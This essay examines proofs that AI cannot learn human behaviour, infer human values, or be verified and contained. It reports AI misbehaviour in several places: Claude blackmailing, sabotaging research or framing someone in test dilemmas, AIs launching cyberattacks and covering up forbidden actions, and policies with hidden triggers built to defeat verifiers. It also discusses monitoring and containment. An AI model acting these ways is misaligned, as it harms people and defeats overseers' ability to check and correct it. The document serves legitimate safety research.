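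In that case, the theorem is correct but means something different. It shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions. As in Angluin's result about random sentences, the examples are random but the standard is still the worst case.

Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Cryptographers rely on functions designed to look random to anyone without the key. Human behaviour has much more structure. In chess, for example, the rules exclude most conceivable responses to a position.

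Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because they gave Dr. Ingenia so many advantages. But they also made her task harder by requiring her method to handle distributions that have nothing to do with people. Since they didn't show that the advantages outweigh the added difficulty, the result isn't a lower bound.

### What existing systems show

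Van Rooij and colleagues expected readers to object that current AI seems human-like. They answer that it seems so only in undemanding tests, and that careful tests show how differently it behaves from humans. They add that existing systems don't meet even the low standard in their theorem.

Careful tests do find differences, as with the order of modifiers. But a system fails the theorem's standard only if it does no better than chance, and language models do far better. If we treat the text so far as the situation and its continuation as the behaviour, even Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld's smallest model was on average only as uncertain as if it were choosing among 87 equally likely options from its entire vocabulary. Larger models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

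Van Rooij and colleagues therefore use "human-like" in two senses, much as the argument from Gold's theorem did with "learnable". In their theorem it means slightly better than chance, while in discussing real systems they use it to mean behaving as people do under any careful test. Current AI may well fail the stricter standard, but that failure isn't evidence for a theorem about the weaker one.

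Van Rooij and Guest also have an objection to AI as a model of the mind that holds whether or not human behaviour is learnable. An article from Radboud University about their work compares AI models to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone understood what causes tides. A model that predicted behaviour perfectly could likewise fail to explain it. The objection is close to Resnik's concern about language models.

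### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy's objection has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. Guerzhoy (2026) restates the objection in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* and credits van Rooij and colleagues with making their argument precise enough for others to find the flaw. He doesn't claim that AI will learn to behave like people. He agrees with them that nobody has proved human-level AI is inevitable, and leaves open whether a different proof could show it is infeasible.

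Such a proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of some property that makes it hard to learn. One candidate is people's ability to carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, including encryption. A learner that saw only the encrypted messages might never learn to predict them. But if the data included people's intermediate steps, or a computer program for the same procedure, the task could become easy. Anyone can make a task unlearnable by hiding the right information, so the proof would have to show that the unlearnable part matters in itself.

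It would also have to account for inductive bias. The network that classified ImageNet had a structure suited to images, because it looked for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. Some structure might suit human behaviour equally well, even if a search without such a bias would be hopeless.

*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, a 2019 paper about the simple rules people use to make decisions, suggests an answer to this. A researcher who is free to choose the environment can always find a simple rule that works well in it. For instance, betting on the more famous competitor is a good strategy if famous competitors usually win. But the rule's existence doesn't show that people could feasibly have found it. Similarly, a good bias for learning human behaviour might exist but be infeasible to find. Engineers did find good biases for images and text, however, so a proof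 would have to show why human behaviour is different.

Guerzhoy's own 2026 argument starts from the fact that humans exist. If everything about people is physical, a physical process on Earth produced beings that use language. Anyone who believes that no physical process could feasibly do this unless P = NP must accept either that P = NP or that our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident.

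This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no process could feasibly produce human-level language. It is less effective against a theorem about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution had no such examples. Guerzhoy's dilemma also omits a possibility he had raised himself in 2024, that a problem can be intractable in general and still have easy instances. Producing beings that use language may be one of those instances.

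## Apply the checks to value learning

An AI that copied a person would copy her mistakes too. If it knew what she was trying to achieve, it could do better than she does and help her in situations she has never faced. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning therefore try to use an agent's behaviour to infer its reward function, which assigns a number to how good each action is for the agent in each situation.

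Most value-learning methods assume that people do what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an AI could infer about people's preferences without that assumption.

### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, so p(R) = π. The policy is the rule that determines what she does in every situation. Her good sense, biases and lapses all belong to the planner. The AI knows her policy perfectly and has to work out R and p from it.

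Suppose Ruth always picks tea over coffee. Here are three explanations:

| | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | −1 | Picks what she wants most |
| Anti-rational | −1 | +1 | Picks what she wants least |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever she wants |

All three predict her choice perfectly. But an AI meant to help her should serve tea if the first is right, coffee if the second is right, and either if the third is right.

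The theorem extends this to every policy and every reward function. For any such pair, some planner turns the reward function into the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Ruth's wishes are underdetermined, meaning that some rival explanation fits the permitted data equally well, however much data there is.

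No better sample of Ruth's behaviour could help with this problem, because the AI already knows everything she would ever do. Gold's learner, by contrast, fails because an adversary can delay important sentences, and drawing the sentences at random removes that difficulty.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how badly an AI might serve someone whose wishes it doesn't know. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. They apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, which says that for any policy π the AI might follow,

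max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)).

In Ruth's case, the wrong drink gives her −1 instead of +1, so she loses 2. An AI that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever drink she wants, and no policy can guarantee less. This is because an AI's regret under a reward function and its regret under the opposite one add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more.

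The bound is a worst case over reward functions, so an AI that serves Ruth tea may well be right that she wants it. Nearly everyone would bet that she does, but it is hard to say what justifies the bet.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The paper's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, doesn't help here. It did help Horning's learner find the right grammar, and it might seem to count against the odd idea that Ruth always picks what she wants least.

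Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Take the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits a person's behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. A few more lines of code can then turn the policy into any of three degenerate explanations:

- She wants nothing, and her planner always produces this policy.
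- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy says, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever the policy says, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

If the extra code takes at most *c* bits, each of these is at most *c* bits longer than the simplest explanation. The same reasoning applies to the true explanation and its opposite, in which she wants the reverse of what she really wants and plans to get as little of it as possible. Turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, so they are about equally complex.

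A prior that halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit can therefore give the true explanation at most 2*ᶜ* times the weight of its opposite, and it might just as easily favour the opposite.

When a learner chooses between grammars, enough sentences can overcome such odds. But Ruth's true wishes and their opposite predict exactly the same behaviour, so no observation changes the odds between them.

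Horning's learner can't separate two grammars that give every sentence the same probability either. This does little harm if we only want to predict or produce speech, but an AI could act in opposite ways depending on which of two reward functions it optimises, even when both explain the same behaviour.

### The step that remains a conjecture

The proof shows that the degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as any that fit. It doesn't show that the true one is more complex than they are, and Armstrong and Mindermann call that a conjecture. They give three reasons to believe it:

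- A reasonable explanation has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the planner would have to include that.
- People disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Choosing one explanation therefore seems to require information that behaviour doesn't contain.
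- Nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to wishes, although philosophers and economists have tried for a long time.

These reasons are suggestive, but human behaviour is so complex that even a very complex explanation can be the shortest one. If Ruth's choices result from her wishes and her flawed planning, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain both. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer, because they have to include the whole policy.

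A similar argument would also seem to count against physics. Simple laws and initial conditions can explain the history of the universe, but so can an empty initial state and a single "law" that lists everything that has happened. Physicists prefer simple laws and have succeeded with them. An argument that ruled out their success would have the same fault as the Ingenia theorem, which would have ruled out image classification.

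The comparison with physics is only partly reassuring. A physicist can test a law on new events, but no behaviour can distinguish Ruth's wishes from their opposite. An AI also needs to separate the planner from the reward function, because it should correct her mistakes and promote her wishes. The shortest program for her behaviour might not divide neatly into those two parts. Even if the conjecture is false and the true explanation is the simplest, it is only a few bits simpler than the alternatives.

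The result also depends on the language the programs are written in. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the true explanation and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which basic steps such as applying a planner to a reward function or adding a minus sign are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

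This dependence is less damaging than it sounds. A language with built-in terms for human motives might make the true explanation the simplest, but if the basic steps are also short in that language, the degenerate explanations are still only *c* bits longer. To make the true explanation much simpler than the degenerate ones, the language would have to make it difficult to negate a motive, and its designer would in effect be supplying the answer.

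Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. The first degenerate explanation has the simplest possible reward function and the other two have very simple planners, so limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner fails to rule out at least one of them. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't rule out the first, and under one further assumption it doesn't rule out the other two.

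### What more behaviour can settle

Some ambiguities disappear with richer data. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an agent that always acts optimally, such as an idealized mouse in a maze. Doubling all its rewards or adding the same amount to each doesn't change its behaviour in any maze, so no amount of data can resolve these ambiguities, but they are harmless. Data also can't rule out that the mouse doesn't care where it goes, since any behaviour would then be optimal.

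Other ambiguities result from seeing only one maze. A mouse that always runs to square *x* might want only *x*, or it might also like square *y*, which happens to be on the way. If it goes to *y* in a new maze where *y* is close and *x* is far away, it must like *y* too.

Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can design any environment needs very few to remove this last kind of ambiguity. The experimenter first offers the mouse choices between pairs of squares, many pairs at a time, until only the best and worst squares remain. For every other square, the mouse then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds of each gamble shows where each square falls on a scale from worst to best. With 100 squares and a margin of error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough. In simulated mazes with rewards between 0 and 10, even the best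 single-maze method misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5.

Real people don't always choose the best option. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an agent that picks better options more often, according to a known formula. For a single choice between tea and coffee, the formula is

P(tea) / P(coffee) = exp((R(tea) − R(coffee)) / λ),

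where λ is a positive number that measures how random the choices are. If Ruth picks tea 73% of the time, tea is worth about λ more to her than coffee.

When choices affect the future, an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for what it leads to. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, the reward function has 30 unknown numbers. Ruth's behaviour gives only 20 independent numbers, so 10 remain free. Cao and colleagues proved that we can find all 30, apart from an added constant, by observing the same agent in two sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors, which measure how much it cares about the future.

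But these theorems assume the planner is already known. If λ were negative, the same choices would imply the opposite wishes in every environment. Observing a person in more environments can therefore show what she wants only after someone has assumed how she pursues it.

Asking Ruth what she wants doesn't automatically help, because her answer is part of her behaviour. An anti-rational Ruth might say "tea" and want coffee. Her answer becomes useful once we assume that people usually mean what they say.

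Evidence from inside the agent could distinguish between aims that produce the same behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She might want to win his money and think that her cards are probably better. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even stronger. These opposite aims lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when the chance of winning was high or low. We would still have to know what the program's variables stood for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

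### Assumptions about people's mistakes

Since behaviour and simplicity aren't enough, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs assumptions about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions.

Such an assumption doesn't have to describe the planner in full. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on how much reward each person loses through her mistakes. Suppose Ruth's rewards for tea and coffee are positive and add up to 1, and that she never loses more than 0.2 by choosing badly. Since she picks tea, its reward must be at least 0.4.

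If people share the same reward function, observing each additional person adds another constraint on what it could be. Kim and colleagues proved that these constraints together can rule out nearly every reward function that an ideal decision-maker's behaviour would rule out, even if none of the people is close to ideal. A reward function that values everything equally always remains possible, as it did for the mouse.

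But if a declared limit is wrong, the method can rule out the truth. An anti-rational Ruth who strongly preferred coffee would violate the limit of 0.2, and her behaviour would not show that she did.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every practical model of how behaviour relates to reward will be wrong somewhere, because a complete one would require answering many of the main questions of psychology. Most current models assume, for example, that people are neutral about risk, but people often aren't. Errors like this matter because they are systematic. If someone makes the same mistake every day, a model that allows only for random mistakes will infer that she wants the result.

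Skalse and Abate therefore ask whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a badly wrong one. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors, but better models reduced them. This is more encouraging than the impossibility theorem, which can't describe gradual improvement because it covers an AI that assumes nothing about the planner.

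The assumptions can also come from everyday judgements. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare these judgements to labelled examples in machine learning. One label might be that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. Another might be that moral values matter more than tastes in food. They think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand.

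### Acting well without the exact reward

An AI may not need to know the exact reward function, just as a sentence generator may not need to identify the language. If we accept the limit of 0.2 on Ruth's mistakes, serving her tea can leave her at most 0.2 worse off, even though the AI still doesn't know which drink she prefers.

Some results address this weaker goal directly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observing an agent in sufficiently varied environments can guarantee a reward function that works in new ones, even if the reward isn't fully identified. Like the earlier theorems, this proof depends on an assumption about how the agent chooses.

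Skalse and Abate point out that if the goal is only to imitate someone, the inferred preferences don't have to be her real ones. But predicting people well is a poor substitute for knowing what they want. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day. Each video appealed partly to the user's preferences and partly to irrational habits, such as being unable to resist a cliffhanger.

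A system with knowledge of both, and so a perfect model of its users' behaviour, got them to watch the whole video about 77% of the time, but their average reward was −2.4, which means they would have been better off doing something else. A system that chose the videos that best matched their preferences got them to finish only 46% of the time, but their average reward was about +3. The exact figures depend on the formula for how much users enjoy a video.

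### How people read one another's wishes

People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people as well as machines. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation.

This resembles the argument from children's success to innate grammar, and it needs similar care. The theorem doesn't represent innateness. A person might know her own wishes by introspection and assume that other people are like her. She might also learn some assumptions from her parents, if she starts by trusting what they say.

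Success in value learning is also harder to check than success in language learning. We can compare a child's grammar with what adults accept. If a friend gives Ruth tea and she smiles, we take the smile as confirmation that she wanted it, but only because we assume that people smile when they get what they want. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, an online essay, suggests that people attribute preferences to others so that they can satisfy those preferences, rather than to predict behaviour. If there is no fact about what someone prefers beyond the judgements people make when they think carefully, the best an AI could do is match those judgements.

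That would be enough for most practical purposes. People infer one another's wishes well enough for everyday life, which shows that a physical system can do so if it has the right assumptions. An AI trained on human writing might acquire many of these assumptions, because people constantly write about why others act as they do, though it would still have to take those explanations at face value.

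### How trained values generalize

Companies that train language models don't rely on behaviour alone to convey what they want. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and act, the company tries to explain any rules it sets and generally favours good judgement over strict rules. The document gives the model information that the learner in the theorem doesn't have.

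Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how such training carries over to new situations. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained it in several ways and measured how often it still misbehaved.

| Training | Tokens | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
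| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set of examples showed the right behaviour in dilemmas very similar to the test, but helped only a little. The good behaviour in these examples is consistent with many lessons, from "blackmail is wrong" to "don't take the bait in stories like this one". Adding reasons seems to have changed which lesson the model learned. The advice used a small fraction of the text but worked about as well as the largest set of dilemmas, and it improved behaviour more on a broader assessment. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, the model misbehaved 19%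 of the time.

Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. In one experiment, this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although neither the constitution nor the stories were about dilemmas like these.

These results are evidence that a language model's inductive bias can favour the lesson its trainers intended, at least when they explain their reasons. The results don't contradict the theorem, because the reasons and the trainers' choice of examples supply normative assumptions. They also don't establish what the model values, because they measure only what it does. Two models with different aims could make the same choices in every test and behave differently elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had trained on dilemmas similar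 to the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Models have also misbehaved outside such tests. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AIs have aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These failures don't confirm the theorem, because a model can misbehave even when its trainers have told it clearly what they want.

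Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic now study models' internal activity to find out why models misbehave and to anticipate how training will affect their alignment. They do this partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Armstrong and Mindermann suggested this approach for Alice. It is more practical for a neural network than for a brain because researchers can record and alter everything that happens inside a network, although they still have to work out what the activity means.

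## Apply the checks to verification

A developer who wants to prove that a system never does something forbidden can at least inspect the whole system, whereas nobody can inspect a person's wishes. Researchers have nevertheless offered several proofs that nobody can verify alignment. These proofs rely either on the halting problem, which rules out any general method, or on computational hardness, which rules out only fast general methods.

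### Proofs about every program

According to Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof works like Pérez-Acle's, with any unsafe program U in place of the forbidden operation. Suppose a program that runs forever without doing anything counts as safe. We build a program that runs some computation without any visible effect and, if the computation finishes, behaves like U. Deciding whether this program is safe would again settle whether the computation finishes. If the program that does nothing counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of U.

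Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this to an AI far more intelligent than people in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). In their version, U harms humans. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm humans and otherwise lets it act. They prove that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether harm will follow. Since a superintelligent machine could simulate any program, they conclude that nobody could contain it.

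That last step doesn't follow. In their model, harming humans is an explicit operation. A machine that simulated any program but always skipped that operation could still carry out every computation, and it would be safe. The proof requires a machine that does whatever the simulated program does. Yampolskiy, who thinks attempts to confine powerful AI will probably fail, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works, "but only for arbitrary programs".

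*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. It again uses Rice's theorem, here to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. The paper adds that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

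Pérez-Acle shows that longer rulebooks don't remove the difficulty. For every rulebook that certifies only safe programs, he constructs a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Any such certificate would therefore be wrong, so none exists, and the program searches forever without performing the operation.

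### Proofs about neural networks

Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language model that reads a limited amount of text and calculates with limited precision, because such a model can't carry out every computation. For these models, the relevant results are about how long verification takes.

The best known comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which covers networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula and is easy to analyse. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

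For these networks, deciding whether any input violates even a simple property is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard. It is in NP because anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on it. It is NP-hard because ReLUs can compute logical operations, which lets a network encode a complicated logic puzzle. For example, if *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) is 1 only when both are 1.

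Yao also shows that verification is coNP-complete. He takes a formula with *m* yes-or-no variables and constructs a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The policy is therefore safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true, as "*p* or not *p*" is. Checking whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem.

A formula may be false for only one of the 2ᵐ possible inputs, so Yao's proof covers only verifiers that must detect failure rates below 2⁻ᵐ. He claims that a required failure rate of one in a billion falls in this range for any sufficiently complex system. This is backwards, because 2⁻ᵐ shrinks as *m* grows. From *m* = 30 onwards, one in a billion is above 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof doesn't apply. For smaller *m*, a computer can test every input, because there are at most 537 million.

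Agarwal combines hardness with a second theorem to argue that no verifier can have all three of these qualities, although it can have any two:

- It never approves a misaligned system.
- It never rejects an aligned one.
- It always finishes quickly.

The second theorem is about verifiers that try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 respond identically to every input below 0.04 or above 0.06, so a tester who tries only those inputs can't tell them apart. But a verifier that can read the system can simply compare its threshold with 0.05. Agarwal defines a verifier as something that receives the system itself, yet the proof assumes that it receives only outputs. The theorem therefore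 applies to behavioural tests but not to verification by inspection.

### Developers choose what to build

Undecidability, like unlearnability in Gold's sense, is a property of a class, not of any one member. Many individual programs are easy to judge, even though no algorithm can judge every program. For example, a program that contains no forbidden operation and has no way to create or call one is safe, however complicated the rest of it is. There are infinitely many such programs.

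Other programs look simple but are hard to judge. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. A developer can avoid writing such programs.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building AI from parts with proven properties and making sure that it always halts. An ordinary neural network already halts, because it performs a fixed number of calculations. If its input has *L* bits, a verifier could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. With 100 bits, there would be about 10³⁰ inputs, so the problem would be decidable but checking every input would be infeasible.

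The more practical suggestion is to filter the network's outputs through a second program, the judge. If an output fails the judge's check, the system replaces it with one known to pass. Every output of the combined system therefore passes the check, and nobody has to verify the network.

Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. This is true only if input length is also limited. Suppose a program receives a number *n*, runs some computation C for *n* steps, and does something unsafe if C has finished by then. The program halts on every input, but it is safe on every input only if C never finishes, so verifying all programs like this would solve the halting problem. The filter avoids this difficulty because it checks only one output at a time.

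Melo and colleagues' approach has other limits, most of which they acknowledge. A system that always halts may still be misaligned. The filter is only as reliable as its judge, and writing a judge that recognises harm brings back the problem of specifying what people want. An agent that calls a model repeatedly may never halt, even if each call does. They suggest stopping the agent after a fixed number of steps.

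*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence* replies to Melo and colleagues. It accepts that people can verify one finite system at one moment, but objects that this verification doesn't extend to whatever the system turns itself into. The objection is right about a system that may rewrite itself freely. But a developer could forbid rewrites, or permit only those that come with a proof of safety. The second rule would block some safe rewrites, and the paper counts such measures as sacrifices developers must make.

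Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restrictions can help with superintelligence. They argue that a machine meant to end epidemics or poverty would need a programming language that can express any computation, and would need the state of the world as its input. The argument about language is weak, because people can still write verifiable programs in a language that can also express unverifiable ones. The need for the world as input is a stronger objection, because someone has to describe the world mathematically before proving anything about a machine's effects on it.

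Developers choose a network's structure and training, but the training process sets its weights, so the network may be hard to verify even if nobody intended that. Developers can then reject it or train another, but none of these theorems shows whether the networks that pass would be capable enough to be useful.

### What verifiers of real networks achieve

Katz and colleagues also built a verifier that worked much better than the hardness result might suggest. It extends the simplex method, which is slow in the worst case but fast in practice. The verifier searches for an input that breaks the required property. It lets some ReLUs have outputs that don't match their inputs and corrects these mismatches as it goes. It only occasionally has to consider a ReLU's on and off states separately. If the search shows that no input breaks the property, the property is proved.

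Katz and colleagues tested their verification tool on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network will always output a "no conflict" advisory if the other aircraft is far enough away, and will never do so if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

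Katz and colleagues verified a useful neural network, so NP-completeness can't mean that nobody can do so. The success of image classification similarly limits what the Ingenia theorem can mean.

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) has since extended the method to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. Other verifiers run faster by calculating only a range of possible values for each unit, but these ranges can be too wide. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 1, a simple range calculation for *x* − *x* gives −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Such a verifier never approves an unsafe network, but wide ranges can make it fail to approve a safe one.

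Agarwal tried such a method on a network with 32 ReLUs meant to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The method certified parts covering up to 49% of the region but failed on those covering 64% or more. This mainly shows the weakness of one fast method, although Agarwal presents it as confirming the theorems. Katz and colleagues' verifier had already handled networks with 300 units. The trained network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so its output may have been below 0.5 in some places.

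Language models are far larger than any of these networks. Agarwal considers exact verification practical for moderate-sized components, such as the controllers built into machines, but lists as an open question how much anyone could verify about today's language models. It is also harder to verify a property like honesty, which nobody has a formula for, than one stated in numbers, such as an aircraft's distance and speed.

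### Does the proof rest on an unproved conjecture?

Some impossibility results depend on conjectures that could be false, so a proof's assumptions are worth checking, as well as which systems it covers.

Proofs that verification is NP-complete or coNP-complete rule out a fast verifier only if P ≠ NP, which is still an assumption. Rice's theorem doesn't need that assumption, and neither does a result by Bergsträßer and colleagues that Großmann cites. They studied simplified transformers in which each attention step picks out a single position in the text, and proved that verifying even simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete. Mathematicians have proved that problems this hard have no fast general solution, whether or not P = NP.

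In October 2026, AI settled two famous conjectures about computational hardness. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained this result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). P versus NP is still open.

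None of the main verification theorems used either conjecture, so all of them stand:

| Result | Systems the verifier must handle | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem and Alfonseca and colleagues | All programs | None |
| Pérez-Acle on time limits | All programs, judged on a limited number of steps | None |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | All transformers of a simplified kind | None |
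| Katz and colleagues | All ReLU networks | P ≠ NP |
| Yao on coNP-completeness | All policies that can encode a logical formula | P ≠ NP |
| Yao on hidden triggers | Policies whose bad behaviour is hidden by cryptography | The cryptography is secure |

The refutation does weaken one of Yao's informal claims, that the time needed for verification grows exponentially as AI becomes more capable. His theorem doesn't establish this, because even if P ≠ NP, the time could grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but slower than exponentially. Someone might have defended the claim by appealing to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that is no longer possible.

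The refutation also doesn't provide a fast verifier. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be too slow to use, and translating a network into 3-SAT may make the problem much longer. But many hardness results in other fields did assume the hypothesis, and they have lost that support.

### Two kinds of worst case

Yao knows that people often ignore worst-case results when an algorithm works well in practice. He argues that they can't do so with advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goals would search for the rare situations where its safeguards fail. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly holds that alignment research must establish "what a system cannot be made to do", so a good average score is not enough.

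Großmann adds that rare failures accumulate. If people use a system a billion times a day and it fails once in a million uses, it will fail a thousand times a day. So although he grants that the hardness results are worst-case, he thinks the worst case is the right standard for a general guarantee.

These are good reasons to require that a system be safe on every input. The theorems also require the verifier to handle every system, which is a different kind of worst case. Katz and colleagues' proofs about aircraft networks meet the first requirement without meeting the second. They cover every input in the stated range, including any an adversary might choose, even though the same verifier could be far too slow on other networks.

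The distinction matters less if the system might be designed to defeat the verifier, as Yao's policies with hidden triggers are. A developer can protect against such systems by rejecting anything the verifier fails to approve before a deadline. If the verifier approves only systems it has proved safe, this rule never accepts an unsafe one, though it may reject many safe ones.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that undecidability and related results "deny 100%-guarantees for security". That is right about a method that must judge every system, but too strong about a stated property of one particular system. They are more cautious in places in their own table, where they mark a proof that AI is uncontrollable as holding "under degenerate conditions".

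Großmann's claim that alignment is not solvable doesn't depend only on hardness. He considers a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to prove AI systems safe using a mathematical model of the world and a precise statement of what counts as safe. He replies that such a proof is only as good as the model and the statement, and that an accurate model of an open, changing world is a strong assumption. Faster verifiers wouldn't remove this difficulty.

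### Can a weaker checker succeed?

Many people expect future AI to be more capable than whatever checks it. A result from Pérez-Acle seems discouraging for such checks, because a checker that is always right about programs using up to *m* bits of memory must itself use nearly *m* bits.

But this applies only to a checker that has to judge every such program without help. If a program comes with a proof of its safety, the checker only has to check the proof. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis succeeded this way, although it concerned a theorem rather than a program's safety. An AI found an argument that complexity theorists had missed for years, and the proof checker Lean confirmed every step, though it could never have found the argument itself.

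Lean verified one answer to a precisely stated question, not the AI that produced it, which could still give a wrong or harmful answer to the next question. The clear successes in verifying whole systems are narrow ones, such as the aircraft networks. No checker has yet proved that a general-purpose AI more capable than itself is safe.

The theorems don't rule out such a success for a system designed to be verified. A capable AI might write the safety proof, since a simple program could check it. People would still have to decide what the proof should establish.

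## Apply the checks to oversight by testing and debate

Nobody has yet proved that a general-purpose AI is safe, so developers rely mostly on tests. They give a model tasks, see what it does and infer how it will behave in use.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer tests a model in 3,000 situations picked at random from those that will arise in use, and it passes every test. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the probability of 3,000 passes would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

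In general, *n* tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n*. Establishing a limit of one failure in a million uses would take about 3 million such tests.

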